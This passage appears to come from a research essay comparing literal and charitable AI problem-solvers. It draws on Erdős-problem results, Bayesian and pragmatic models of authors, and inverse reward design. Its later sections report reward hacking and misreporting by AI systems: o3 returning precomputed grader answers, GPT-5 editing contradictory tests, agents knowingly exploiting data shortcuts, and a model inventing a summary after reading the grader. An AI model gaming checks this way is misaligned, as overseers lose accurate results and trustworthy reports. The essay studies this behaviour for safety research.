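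As written, the question has trivial solutions. If $a = n$, then $k = b$ and the two sides are equal, so the division always works and $k$ can be arbitrarily large. Sothanaphan notes that one way to exclude such families is to require that $a$ and $b$ be at most $(1-\epsilon)n$ for some $\epsilon > 0$. The statement on Bloom's site did not make the intended restrictions clear.

On 4 January 2026 Kevin Barreto announced a proof that settled one version of the problem, but nobody was sure Erdős had meant that version. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had written an informal argument, and Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, had turned it into a proof in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. Participants in the site's forum discussed the wording, agreed on which version was the real problem, and agreed to treat the result as partial.

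On 5 January Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could be extended to that version. It replied that it could, and on 6 January Aristotle produced a second formal proof. The theorem is that for any constants $0 < C_1 < C_2$ and $0 < \epsilon < \tfrac12$, there are infinitely many solutions with $a$ and $b$ between $\epsilon n$ and $(1-\epsilon)n$ and

$$C_1 \log n < k < C_2 \log n.$$

The proof sets $n = 2m$, $b = m$ and $a = m + k$. Then $\binom{m+k}{k}$ must divide $\binom{2m}{m}$, and a counting argument shows that this holds for some values of $m$. Setting $a = n$ does not help here, because $a$ must stay well below $n$.

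Some people at first thought that the second proof had relied on a human's mathematical observation, but Barreto clarified that it had not. The problem is now regarded as the first Erdős problem that AI fully resolved autonomously. The systems found the proofs on their own, but people decided which theorem would count as a solution. Without that decision, the work would probably have stopped on 4 January with a valid proof of a version that the forum did not accept as the problem.

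The forum's participants had to judge what a mathematician would find worth asking, but they did not need a detailed understanding of Erdős's psychology. They might have reached the same interpretation by choosing the hardest available reading, a rule that a later section examines.

### Problem 124

Aristotle had already solved another Erdős problem in late November 2025, and here it is still unclear whether the answer was in the gap. Problem 124 starts with several whole numbers $d_1, \dots, d_r$, each at least 3, such that

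$$\sum_{i=1}^{r} \frac{1}{d_i - 1} \ge 1.$$

The numbers 3, 4 and 7 qualify, since $\tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \tfrac16 = 1$. The question is whether every large enough integer is a sum of powers of these numbers, with each power of each number used at most once.

If the powers include $d_i^0 = 1$, the answer is yes, and the proof takes a few lines. List all the powers in increasing order. A known result, Brown's criterion, implies that every positive integer is a sum of terms from such a list if the first term is 1 and each later term is at most one more than the sum of the terms before it. Let $t$ be the next term. For each $d_i$, the powers already listed are $1, d_i, d_i^2$ and so on, up to the last one before some power $d_i^{e_i} \ge t$. They add up to

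$$\frac{d_i^{e_i} - 1}{d_i - 1} \ge \frac{t-1}{d_i - 1}.$$

Adding these sums for all the $d_i$ gives at least $t - 1$, which is what the criterion requires.

The harder version comes from a 1996 paper by Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li. It requires the answer to hold even if the sums can use only powers from some higher exponent onward, and it assumes that the $d_i$ have no common factor. The list then no longer starts with 1, so the short proof fails. The mathematician Terence Tao points out that Erdős stated the problem in three papers but left out a key hypothesis in two of them, and that without it the problem follows from Brown's criterion. Nobody seems to have noticed this until Boris Alexeev ran Aristotle on the problem and it found a solution within hours.

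Bloom discussed the result in the forum thread *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025). He confirmed that Aristotle had correctly solved a problem that Erdős asked in at least one source, but added that the proof appeared to have no bearing on the harder version. He speculated that Erdős might have meant the harder version and miswritten it. However, the 1996 paper does not mention the easy argument, which Bloom took as weak evidence that its authors had overlooked it. If so, Erdős may have wanted an answer to the easy question. The surviving evidence doesn't settle which problem Erdős had in mind in the 1990s, so it is unclear whether Aristotle solved the one he intended.

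The Lean statement, which came from a public collection of formal problem statements described in *Formal Conjectures* (2026), also included an unintended extra hypothesis. Aristotle's proof did not use that hypothesis, so the mistake did no harm. In a comment reproduced in Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*, Alexeev described what Aristotle had proved as a faithful formalization of a strengthening of the conjecture on Bloom's page. That seems right, but the page gave the easier version of the problem, so a formal statement could be faithful to the page and still miss what the author wanted.

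### Loopholes in scoring programs

Erdős stated his problems in ordinary language. AlphaEvolve, the Google DeepMind system from the previous section, needs both a problem statement and a program that scores each attempt. In that respect it is closer to a literal solver, because it keeps an attempt only if the score is good enough.

As the previous section described, AlphaEvolve exploited checks that tested a condition only at separate points. It also exploited problem set-ups that relied on answers from cheap, unreliable language models. Georgiev and colleagues call this behaviour a "cheating phenomenon". Testing only at separate points is a mathematical approximation, and a system that knew nothing about people could exploit it just as well. The language models were fallible judges, much like the human reviewers in Kumar and Garrabrant's argument.

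AlphaEvolve uses a language model to propose new programs, and that model does respond to what users want. Georgiev and colleagues found that a good hint from an expert nearly always improved the results considerably. But the scoring program still determines which proposals are kept, whatever the prompt contains.

Computer-checked proofs can have loopholes too. *Formal Conjectures* notes that a model could change the surrounding definitions so that Lean accepts a proof of something other than the intended statement. The project therefore runs separate checking tools alongside Lean, and people inspect any solutions the systems find.

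### Why systems that know about people still answered literally

Aletheia, AlphaEvolve and GPT-5.2 Pro are not human-blind, because their language models learned from human writing, including a great deal of mathematics. They must contain some information about what mathematicians usually mean, but they still produced answers that no mathematician wanted.

A solver therefore needs more than an author model to be charitable. It also has to apply the model when it chooses a reading, and the rest of the system must not undo that choice. Aletheia's checker was poor at catching both misreadings and wrong proofs, and it approved 137 fundamentally flawed answers. Even a solver that tries to be charitable will misread a technical term if it can't tell which of two accepted definitions applies.

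Ordinary AI systems often fail to recover the intended reading of a loosely stated problem. A human-blind AI, one without knowledge of people, therefore loses less relative to them than a comparison with an ideal charitable solver would suggest. The size of the loss is unknown because none of these trials included a human-blind system.

### Results on better-checked problems

Other trials in 2026 found far fewer misreadings. In February Aletheia attempted First Proof, a set of ten research problems that mathematicians had already solved but whose solutions were not yet public. Feng and colleagues ran Aletheia twice on the unchanged statements, and it answered six of the ten each time. It misinterpreted the problem in only one of the 12 answers, and it solved that problem in the other run.

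*OEIS Open* (2026) discusses a larger set of conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, a reference work on number patterns. AlphaProof Nexus, another Google DeepMind system, settled 44 of them, working from formal statements. Its developers reported that a human had reviewed all 44 and found no formal statement that misrepresented its conjecture.

| Problems | Answers examined | Answers to an unintended problem |
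|---|---|---|
| Open Erdős problems (Feng and colleagues) | 63 valid answers | 50 |
| First Proof (Feng and colleagues) | 12 answers from two runs | 1 |
| Integer sequences (*OEIS Open*) | 44 settled conjectures | 0 |

The rows differ in too many ways to show a trend. The First Proof runs used stronger Gemini models than the Erdős trial did. The First Proof problems were also better prepared, because their authors had already proved them, and proving a statement requires noticing which conditions it needs. For the integer sequences, the developers told Gemini to choose 500 interesting, nontrivial conjectures from 2,649, which would have removed many statements with an absurdly easy reading. *OEIS Open* still states that some of the conjectures are probably misstated.

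Epoch AI uses a stricter filter in a benchmark of 68 Erdős problems that were open in August 2026. Bloom chose only problems whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person had produced it. This rules out any statement that Bloom knew to have a trivial solution. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) calls the community's running list of AI work on Erdős problems an "observational register of heterogeneous activity". The list does not track a fixed set of attempts, so it cannot be used to calculate how often AI systems misread problems.

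*Formal Conjectures* gives the best evidence of how often carefully reviewed statements contain errors. The collection holds 7,559 statements in Lean, and people with relevant expertise review every contribution. Contributors have still had to fix 291 statements that did not capture the intended mathematics. The most common fault was mistranslating a clear statement into Lean. In other cases, the original statement left out a detail that experts take for granted or was itself wrong.

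The original statement of Problem 978 in Erdős's list left out several conditions. The problem asks whether infinitely many values $f(n)$ of a polynomial $f$ are free of $(k-2)$th powers, meaning that no prime raised to the power $k-2$ divides them. If some such prime power divides *every* value of $f$, the answer is trivially no. After several attempts to formalize the problem, the statement excluded this case and required $k$ to be greater than 3 and not a power of two.

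Automated provers help to find these faults. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof regularly tries to prove or disprove statements in the collection, and when people inspect the results, they mostly discover misstatements. A literal solver is good at this job because it answers a bad statement as written instead of repairing it first, though someone still has to read the answers.

An audit of 100 statements in the collection that were not labelled as open found at least 14 that were unfaithful to their sources. Seven of these were still valid problems at least as hard as the intended ones, and four could not be proved. Only three weakened the intended claim, which would let a solver earn credit for proving too little. The rate may be higher among open problems, because they have no known proof to check the wording against.

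Even an official statement can allow an answer that leaves some people unsatisfied. OpenAI has proved that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. This establishes two of the four alternatives in the official statement of the Millennium Prize problem, and the formal proof uses the version in *Formal Conjectures* almost unchanged. The official statement expressly allows a force in those two alternatives, so the proof does not exploit a loophole. But it does not by itself show whether solutions can break down without a force.

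A human-blind solver would probably resemble AlphaProof more than Aletheia, since it would receive formal statements. It would not have to decide which kind of convolution Erdős meant, because the translator would already have chosen one. Avoiding most of Aletheia's 50 misreadings would be up to the translator. If a problem lacked a condition, as problem 75 did, the formal statement would lack it too, and the solver could not tell from the statement that anything was wrong.

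## How a charitable solver infers what the author meant

A charitable solver works backwards from what an author wrote to what the author probably meant. Bayes' rule describes how to do this. It scores each possible meaning by how many authors want it and by how often those authors would write this particular specification:

$$P(\text{meaning} \mid \text{specification}) \propto P(\text{specification} \mid \text{meaning}) \times P(\text{meaning}).$$

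The last factor is the *prior* and the one before it is the *likelihood*. The symbol $\propto$ means "proportional to", so the solver must rescale the scores to add up to 1.

### Two facts about people who want lists sorted

Take the specification that asks only for an ascending list, and call it the short form. Suppose that 99% of the authors who set sorting tasks want a true sort, and that 20% of these forget to require the same elements. The other 1% want exactly what they wrote. They might be testing the specification, for example, and want to see the shortest list it lets through. These authors always write the short form. A solver that receives the short form can then calculate

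$$P(\text{true sort} \mid \text{short form}) = \frac{0.2 \times 0.99}{0.2 \times 0.99 + 1 \times 0.01} \approx 0.95,$$

so it should return [1,2,3]. If the two kinds of author were equally common, the same calculation would give 0.1/0.6, or about 17%, and the empty list would be the better guess. The break-even point is where five authors in six want a true sort.

The missing condition is evidence against a true sort, because only a fifth of the authors who want a true sort leave it out, while all those who want an arbitrary ascending list do. The solver still infers a true sort, but only because so few people want an arbitrary ascending list. If the authors were experts who forgot the condition one time in 200, the probability of a true sort would fall to about 33%, even with the 99% prior. The same specification should therefore be read differently depending on who wrote it.

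Both inputs, the 99% and the 20%, are facts about authors, so a solver couldn't derive them even if it knew every theorem about sorting.

The probabilities do not settle the answer by themselves, because some mistakes cost more than others. If $U(a, m)$ is the value of answer $a$ to an author who meant $m$, and $s$ is the specification, the solver should choose the answer that maximises

$$\sum_m P(m \mid s)\, U(a, m).$$

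If the solver is 95% confident that the author wanted a sort, it should return [1,2,3] unless wrongly giving that answer to a tester is about 20 times as bad as giving an empty list to someone who wanted a sort.

### Grice and rational speech acts

The philosopher Paul Grice argued in 1975 that people in conversation follow a *cooperative principle*, meaning they try to contribute what the conversation's shared purpose requires. He spelled this out in maxims: be truthful, give as much information as the listener needs but no more, stay relevant and be clear. A listener who assumes the speaker is following these maxims can infer more than the speaker says. If a teacher says some of the students passed, the listener concludes that some failed, because a teacher who knew that everyone had passed would have said so.

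The *rational speech acts* model turns this idea into a calculation. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) describes its basic version, which dates from 2012 and has three layers.

1. A *literal listener* $L_0$ hears an utterance $u$ and rules out every state of the world $s$ in which $u$ is false. The remaining states keep their relative probabilities.
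2. A *speaker* $S_1$ who wants to convey $s$ chooses an utterance by how likely the literal listener is to recover $s$ from it, minus the effort $C(u)$ of saying it:

$$P_{S_1}(u \mid s) \propto \exp\big(\alpha\,[\log P_{L_0}(s \mid u) - C(u)]\big).$$

3. A *pragmatic listener* $L_1$ applies Bayes' rule to that speaker:

$$P_{L_1}(s \mid u) \propto P_{S_1}(u \mid s)\,P(s).$$

The number $\alpha$ controls how reliably the speaker picks the best utterance. When $\alpha = 0$, the speaker chooses at random, and when $\alpha$ is large, the speaker almost always picks the best one.

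Their worked example has a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, and the speaker wants to point out one of them with a single word. A literal listener who hears "blue" gives each blue object a probability of 50%. But a speaker who meant the circle could have said "circle", which fits only one object and is therefore twice as useful as "blue". With $\alpha$ set to 1, that speaker says "blue" a third of the time. A speaker who meant the blue square says "blue" half the time, because "square" also fits two objects. The pragmatic listener compares one half with one third and gives the blue square a probability of 60%.

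Scontras and colleagues add that a strong enough prior can overturn this inference. In this example, the circle is the better guess if the listener beforehand thought it more than one and a half times as likely as the blue square to be the object of interest.

The sorting example is a small case of the same model. The meanings are "true sort" and "any ascending list", and the utterances are the short form and a long form that also requires the same elements. The short form fits both meanings, so a literal listener with no other information gives a true sort 50%. The long form gives it 100%. If $\alpha$ is 2 and effort is ignored, an author who wants a true sort writes the short form with probability

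$$\frac{0.5^2}{0.5^2 + 1^2} = 0.2,$$

which is exactly the 20% assumed earlier. If $\alpha$ is 10, the author almost never leaves the condition out. A solver that expects this kind of author gives a true sort only about 9%, even with the 99% prior. Assuming that authors are highly rational therefore makes a solver less forgiving, because it treats every omission as deliberate.

The author may also omit the condition because they expect the listener to know already that nearly everyone wants a true sort. The short form then conveys the meaning with probability 99%, so the long form adds almost nothing. With $\alpha$ at 2, the author now leaves the condition out about half the time, or more often if writing it takes effort, and the solver's confidence in a true sort rises to about 98%. This explains why people leave out what seems too obvious to write down, but it works only if the author and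 the solver share the same expectations.

All of this supports the premise that a charitable solver needs a model of the author. This is true by construction in the rational speech acts framework, where every listener above the literal level has an internal model of the speaker, as *Communicating with Speakers and Listeners of Different Pragmatic Levels* (2024) notes. That model is very simple, though. The speaker has only one thing to convey, a list of possible messages, and a number for how carefully they choose among them.

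### Pragmatic program synthesis

In *Program Synthesis with Pragmatic Communication*, Pu, Ellis and colleagues at MIT (2020) built a program synthesiser on this thin model. Users specify a program by giving examples of what it should do. Given the example that "Richard Feynman" should become "Mr Feynman", a synthesiser may return a program that prints "Mr Feynman" whatever the input. The usual remedy was a prior that favours natural-looking programs, for instance by penalising fixed text. One earlier system with such a penalty copied the "r" in "Mr" from "Richard" instead of writing it out, so it turned "Stephen Wolfram" into "Ms Wolfram".

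Pu and colleagues made the synthesiser a pragmatic listener, which infers which program would have led a helpful user to choose the given examples. They illustrate the method with a row of four cells, some of which form an unbroken filled segment. The user says that the two middle cells are filled. Four segments fit: the middle pair, the first three cells, the last three, and the whole row. A literal listener assigns each a probability of 25%.

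The pragmatic listener considers what else the user could have said. A user who meant the whole row would probably have mentioned an end cell, since fewer segments include one. The listener assigns 31% to the middle pair, which is the intended answer, 28% to the first three cells, 21% to the last three and 19% to the whole row. The two three-cell segments differ in probability mostly because the model treats the examples as a sequence, so their order affects the result.

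They then tested the method on 48 people, who worked with two simulated robots, one a literal listener and the other a pragmatic one. People had to get each robot to reproduce coloured patterns on a seven-by-seven grid by placing as few symbols as possible. They needed 2.8 fewer symbols on average with the pragmatic robot, and 77% found it easier to work with. Some reported that the pragmatic robot inferred a pattern's size from the corners, whereas with the literal robot they also had to mark the empty space around the pattern.

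Pu and colleagues did not train the robot on any data from users. Its author model had only an assumption that people choose informative examples and a table of which examples fit which programs. This suggests that a solver may be able to interpret specifications charitably without a detailed model of human psychology. But the domain had only 17,976 programs, few enough for exact calculation, and users could see the robot's guess after every symbol and correct it. Examples are also a special kind of specification because everyone knows they are incomplete. An author who forgets the permutation condition, however, has made a mistake, which the model of a helpful speaker can explain only as noise.

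### Inverse reward design

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies similar reasoning to objectives. Designers often tell a robot what to do through a *reward function*, which scores each outcome. The paper treats the function the designer wrote as evidence about the one the designer wanted, and explicitly compares the designer to the speaker in Gricean models of language.

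In its main example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests her reward function on maps that contain only dirt, grass and targets. The robot later meets lava, which her function does not penalise. If it takes the function literally, it may drive into the lava.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that a designer picks a reward function because it produces good behaviour *in the situations the designer had in mind*. Let $\tilde w$ be the weights that Alice wrote, $w^*$ the weights she wanted and $\tilde M$ her test maps. Let $\phi(\xi)$ describe what a path $\xi$ crosses, such as how much grass. The likelihood is

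$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\Big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}\big[w^{*\top}\phi(\xi) \,\big|\, \xi \text{ follows } \tilde w \text{ in } \tilde M\big]\Big),$$

where $\beta$ says how good Alice is at designing rewards. The expected value measures how much she would have liked what she saw in testing. There was no lava on her maps, so every possible weight on lava would have produced the same behaviour there. The reward function she wrote is therefore no evidence at all about what she thinks of lava.

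This shows the robot where its instructions carry no information. It then samples reward functions that fit the evidence and plans for the worst of them, which leads it to avoid lava. In simulation, robots that planned this way entered lava much less often than robots that took the reward function literally. They also did better when two sensors that had always agreed in testing began to disagree. Both kinds of robot did worse in the most difficult version, which first sorted each patch of ground into a familiar terrain type. A 2018 follow-up, *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, lets designers write a separate reward function for each of several environments and combines them as separate pieces of evidence.

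The same reasoning applies to the sorting task. Suppose the author tried the short form on a solver that could only swap neighbouring elements. The outputs would always have been correct, so the author would have had no reason to add the permutation condition. A charitable solver that knows about this test should not treat the omission as evidence against a true sort, so its confidence stays at 99%. The useful fact about the author is which cases they had looked at, and the solver could learn this from a test log without knowing anything about the author's personality.

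But a solver can know that the specification is uninformative without knowing what the author wanted. The robot avoids lava because it plans for the worst, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that it would avoid an unexpected pot of gold for the same reason. They suggest using the remaining uncertainty to decide what to ask the designer. They also admit that the method cannot work well unless the prior gives some weight to a good approximation of the true reward function, and that their model of designers' mistakes is simple.

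### When the author model is wrong

A charitable solver with a bad author model can be confidently wrong, and nothing in the specification would reveal the error. Suppose a solver assumes that 99% of authors want a true sort, but it works for a team that tests specifications, where only half of the requests come from people who want one. When it receives the short form, it reports 95% confidence that the author wants a true sort, but it is right only 17% of the time.

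In that setting the literal answer is also the useful one, because the empty list shows the team that a condition is missing, whereas [1,2,3] hides the fault. People who maintain collections of formal mathematical statements likewise need literal answers, because they find misstatements by letting a prover exploit them. If Erdős meant the easy version of problem 124, a charitable solver that added the "missing" hypothesis would have replaced his question with its own.

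In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) asked which mistaken assumption about people is safer for a robot that learns an objective by watching a person. A *literal* person simply pursues the objective, while a *pedagogic* person acts to teach the robot the objective. The robot is also called literal or pedagogic, depending on which kind of person it assumes it is watching.

In their example, a robot must learn whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is, a literal person is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, while a pedagogic person always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. The robot sees someone walk on the pavement. Starting from even odds, a robot that assumes the person is literal concludes there is a one in three chance that walking on the grass is allowed, while a robot that assumes the person is pedagogic is certain that it is not. If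 the person was not trying to teach the robot anything, the second robot is more certain than the evidence justifies.

They prove a general result for any game in which the person and the robot share the same payoff $U$. Call the literal person $H_0$, and let the literal robot $R_0$ be the best possible partner for that person. The pedagogic person $H_1$ does at least as well with $R_0$ as the literal person does, and the pedagogic robot $R_1$ is the best partner for $H_1$. Then

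$$U(H_0, R_1) \le U(H_0, R_0) \le U(H_1, R_0) \le U(H_1, R_1).$$

The first and third inequalities hold because each robot is the best partner for the person it expects, and the second holds by the definition of $H_1$. Therefore, a literal robot with a pedagogic person never does worse than a pedagogic robot with a literal person. However, the theorem compares only these two mismatches, so it does not determine which robot to build when nobody knows what proportion of people are teaching.

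Milli and Dragan's data are more direct evidence on that question. They used demonstrations from an earlier experiment, in which 60 people crossed grids with tiles of three colours, each colour either safe or dangerous. Some participants were told to teach a later player which colours were safe, and others just played. As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot did worst with people who were just playing. It also did slightly worse than the literal robot with people who were trying to teach, but that difference was not statistically significant.

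One reason is that the teachers varied, and only 70% of them fit the pedagogic model better than the literal one. In a simulation with that mix of teachers, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, which would still have beaten the literal robot. People must therefore also have departed from the model in ways the researchers had not identified.

A model that predicts people better did not help either, and Milli and Dragan show how it can make the inference worse. In their example, meanings A and B each produce the same ambiguous message a third of the time, and every other message identifies its meaning. The better predictor has these frequencies right, so a listener who uses it and starts from even odds stays at 50% after hearing the ambiguous message. The worse predictor overstates how often B produces that message, so a listener who uses it leans towards B. This listener's inferences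 are better overall, because B was more common in the data and produced two of the three ambiguous messages.

The literal robot in these experiments still infers what the person wants from what the person does, so it is not a literal solver. It just assumes less about the person's intentions towards the robot. The result therefore favours a model of the author that makes fewer assumptions, but does not show that a solver can do without a model altogether. For specifications, the equivalent advice is not to read too much into an omission unless there is good reason to think the author chose every condition with the solver in mind.

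### Knowing what is meant and acting on it

A solver can correctly infer what an author meant and still choose its answer by some other rule. For example, it might ignore the author's meaning and pick whichever answer is most likely to pass the tests. Aletheia might prefer easy readings for this reason, or because it fails to recognise the intended reading, and its answers alone are not enough to tell which.

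The same difficulty affects the measure that Schneier and Raghavan (2026) propose in *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”*. It would measure the gap between what a reasonable person would have taken a user's request to mean and what the AI agent did. They distinguish two kinds of failure. A "Dionysus" genie satisfies the wording in an unwanted way, for example by buying a plantation when asked for coffee. A "golem" genie does what the user meant but does damage along the way, for example by breaking into an airline's database to book a flight.

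Schneier and Raghavan propose tests built around tempting misreadings and shortcuts, including some tasks with no honest solution. They would score the two failures separately and together, weight each failure by the harm it would cause, and run the same model with different degrees of freedom to act. They would also measure whether the agent gets the job done, so that it could not score perfectly by refusing or asking endless questions. They have no results yet. It would be useful to know how often agents fail to do what was meant, but an agent that buys a coffee plantation when asked for coffee counts the same whether it misunderstood the request or ignored it. To tell these cases apart, a tester also has to find out how the agent interpreted the request.

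In 2025, the evaluation organisation METR asked OpenAI's o3 whether its approach to certain tasks matched what the user intended. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* describes a task in which o3 had to write fast numerical code. The model planned to find the answer that the scoring program had already calculated and return it. METR asked o3 ten times whether this plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, o3 reliably said that its exploits were what the user intended.

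Telling o3 what was wanted barely helped on one task. METR added instructions to solve the problem as intended or not to cheat, and o3 still planned an exploit in most runs. It planned one in 14 of 20 runs when the prompt described the work as helping scientists with research that had real consequences.

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) left models little room to misunderstand the task. They altered the tests in existing programming benchmarks to contradict the written description, and told the models to follow the description and to stop if the tests were flawed. Any program that passed must therefore have violated the description. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks in large software projects when one expected value was wrong, and 54% when two tests contradicted each other. No ordinary function returns two different values for the same input, so passing contradictory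 tests requires a trick, such as editing the tests or returning an object that counts as equal to anything, and it is hard to use such a trick without noticing the contradiction.

But GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of the shorter, self-contained problems with one wrong value, and the wording of the prompt could greatly change its pass rate. On contradictory versions of those problems, stricter instructions cut the pass rate from 92% to 1%. In the large projects, letting the model flag a faulty task for a human and stop cut it from 54% to 9%. The model evidently had the information it needed to behave well, but whether it used that information depended on what other options it had.

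More recent models show the same pattern on data analysis. Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, gave seven AI agents, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, tables of data from which to predict a target value. In one task, each row belonged to a source such as a user or device, and the target was

$$y = \beta^\top x + b_e + \text{noise}.$$

A model can learn the first term from the features $x$, but it can only look up the offset $b_e$, which is specific to source $e$ and unrelated to $x$. Looking up the offsets raised the score on the visible test data because that data came from the same sources as the training data. It did not help on the hidden data, which came from new sources.

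AI judges classified 57.1% of the submissions across three tasks as exploiting a shortcut. Six of the seven agents showed some awareness of what they were doing in 88% to 100% of these runs. An explicit rule against such shortcuts lowered the overall rate only from 60.2% to 54.0%, though GPT-5.4's rate fell by 24 percentage points. Asking agents to assess the validity of each experiment as they logged it made no difference.

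An agent can be aware of a shortcut without knowing that the user would object to it. DeepSeek V4 Pro described the shortcut as a success in 77.9% of its exploiting runs and questioned its validity in only 1.1%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned it in 34.7%, and those runs are better evidence of agents acting against what they know. Looking up a known source is also sensible if future data will come from the same sources, so the agents may have had a defensible reading of the task without the explicit rule, but the 54% rate with the rule in place is harder to excuse.

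The gap extends beyond numerical scores. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues describe a data-entry task in which one of the articles to be summarised was missing. Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the empty file, read the scoring program, saw that it checked only the format, and made up a summary. *EvilGenie* (2025) found that exploits were far more common on problems whose tests rejected some answers that the written statement could reasonably allow. On such problems, a solver may lose points for acting on a sensible reading.

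*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, suggests that training can widen the gap. The researchers took versions of o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training, and trained copies of each version on invented documents. In one set of documents, OpenAI's leadership valued honesty, while the automatic *grader*, which scores the model's work in training, rewarded finishing the task. The other set reversed these preferences. Each copy then faced a task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

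A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Both copies had information about what the leadership wanted, but the late version mostly did what the grader rewarded instead. The strength of this trend varied across the evaluations, and neither version is the o3 that OpenAI released.

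This gives some support to human-blind AI, because the late version of o3 used what it had learned about its grader to decide when to break a promise. Kumar and Garrabrant feared something similar from systems that model the people who judge them.

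## How much a solver must know about the author

Giving a human-blind system one fact about people who sort lists would probably not make it much more dangerous, but giving it a full account of human psychology would defeat the purpose of keeping it human-blind. Whether charitable solving is compatible with human-blind AI therefore depends on how much information the solver needs and what that information is about.

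### The argument from bits

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, has argued that any useful system needs a lot of information about what people want. A *bit* is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, so each bit about what people want halves the set of behaviours left to choose from. Nearly all possible behaviours are useless to people, so a system needs many bits to pick out a useful one. Shah concludes that a system with that much information has, in effect, a model of people.

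The sorting task shows how to do the count. With $S$ as the set of answers that meet the specification and $W$ as the set the author would accept, a solver that finds every answer in $S$ equally plausible is missing

$$\log_2 \frac{|S|}{|S \cap W|}$$

bits. For [3,1,2], the solver considered 40 lists, of which 20 were ascending. The written specification therefore supplied one bit, and $\log_2 20$, or about 4.3 bits, were missing. Requiring the output to have the same length as the input supplies one of these, and requiring the same elements supplies the other 3.3.

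A solver that already knows the right length still needs 16.5 bits to determine the answer if the input holds the numbers 1 to 10, and about 1,993 bits if it holds the numbers 1 to 1,000. The permutation condition supplies all of these bits, but picking that condition from a list of 1,000 candidates takes only about 10 bits, however long the input is. The number of bits needed to determine the answer is therefore a poor guide to how much the solver must know.

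Shah could reply that a real task needs many such conditions. That is true of a transit network, but even 1,000 choices from a list of 1,000 candidates come to about 10,000 bits, which is less than a page of plain text. This calculation makes the solver's task look easier than it is, because someone who knows what people care about must first write the list, and nobody knows how to write a complete one for an open-ended task. Still, a page of conditions is not a model of human psychology, so the number of bits alone cannot support the argument.

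A narrow task also needs fewer conditions than a broad one. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* suggests that adequately describing "cure cancer", including not killing the patient, might be simpler than describing everything people value, though still very difficult. Human-blind AI would only need descriptions of single tasks.

### Conventions, domain facts and psychology

Shah also assumes that information about what people want is information about people. The table groups some of the gaps described so far by what would have filled them.

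| Task | What the solver lacked | Kind of information |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting [3,1,2] | "Sort" means rearranging the same elements | Convention |
| Low-energy carbon | Atoms cannot all sit at one point | Domain fact |
| Optical system | A lens 20 metres thick is no use to anyone | Fact about users' circumstances |
| Erdős problems that mention convolution | Which definition Bloom's site uses | Convention |
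| Erdős problem 75 | A condition printed in a 1982 paper | Published record |
| Erdős problem 728 | Which version was worth asking | Judgement about mathematicians |
| Two customers called Smith | Whether this author cares about their order | Fact about one author |

Only the last two rows require anything like a model of someone's mind. The lens needs a size limit, which an engineer can write as a number.

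In the Erdős study, most of the missing information concerned conventions, because Aletheia lacked the definitions on Bloom's site. Choosing between two accepted meanings of a term takes at most one bit of information, but that choice could decide whether weeks of checking ended in a solution or a curiosity. One page of definitions would have settled the meaning for every problem that used the term. Feng and colleagues plan to propose revised statements for the misread problems, which would put the missing information in the specification, where even a literal solver could use it.

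Conventions do not entirely remove the need to model the author. Somebody had to know what Erdős meant by "complete" before Bloom's site could define it. But that person did this once, in advance, and the solver receives only the definition, which would not help it guess which errors a reviewer will overlook.

Sothanaphan recounts that forum participants had to identify the real question in problem 728, which a list of definitions would not have settled. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which describes Epoch AI's benchmark of open Erdős problems, reports the same difficulty with several others, including problems 138, 208 and 812. Where a statement contained several candidate questions, the benchmark's creators chose the one that best captured its "spirit". This was usually the hardest, so a solver that always chose the hardest would have agreed with them most of the time, but the exceptions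 depended on human judgement.

Some of that judgement is public. Erdős often offered money for solutions, and the size of a prize reflected how hard or important he thought the problem was. If he offered a large prize for a question that has a three-line answer under one reading, he probably meant another. This inference depends on what Erdős thought of the problem, but a solver could make it knowing only the size of the prize.

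### The Do-What-I-Mean hierarchy

Arbital's *Do-What-I-Mean hierarchy*, by the AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, ranks systems by how well they understand their users. Its running example is an AI told to cure a patient's cancer.

At the lowest of the six levels, the AI does not understand human intentions. It may propose a plan that removes the cancer and kills the patient, and its users have to veto such plans. Human-blind AI can work at this level, but it may be slow. In the sorting task, a solver that tries shorter lists first would propose 14 wrong answers before it reached [1,2,3], unless the author replaced the individual vetoes with a general condition.

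"Do What You Don't Know I Dislike" is one level up. At this level, the AI has a general idea of which things matter to people, such as health, so its plan for removing the cancer also seals the blood vessels it cuts. It needs fewer rounds of questions before its users approve. A human-blind system could do part of this if its builders gave it a list of quantities to protect, such as the patient's pulse and blood pressure, and it used its medical knowledge to work out which plans disturb them. The AI in Arbital's version also predicts that users will prefer plans that are good for people's health, and this prediction is a small author model.

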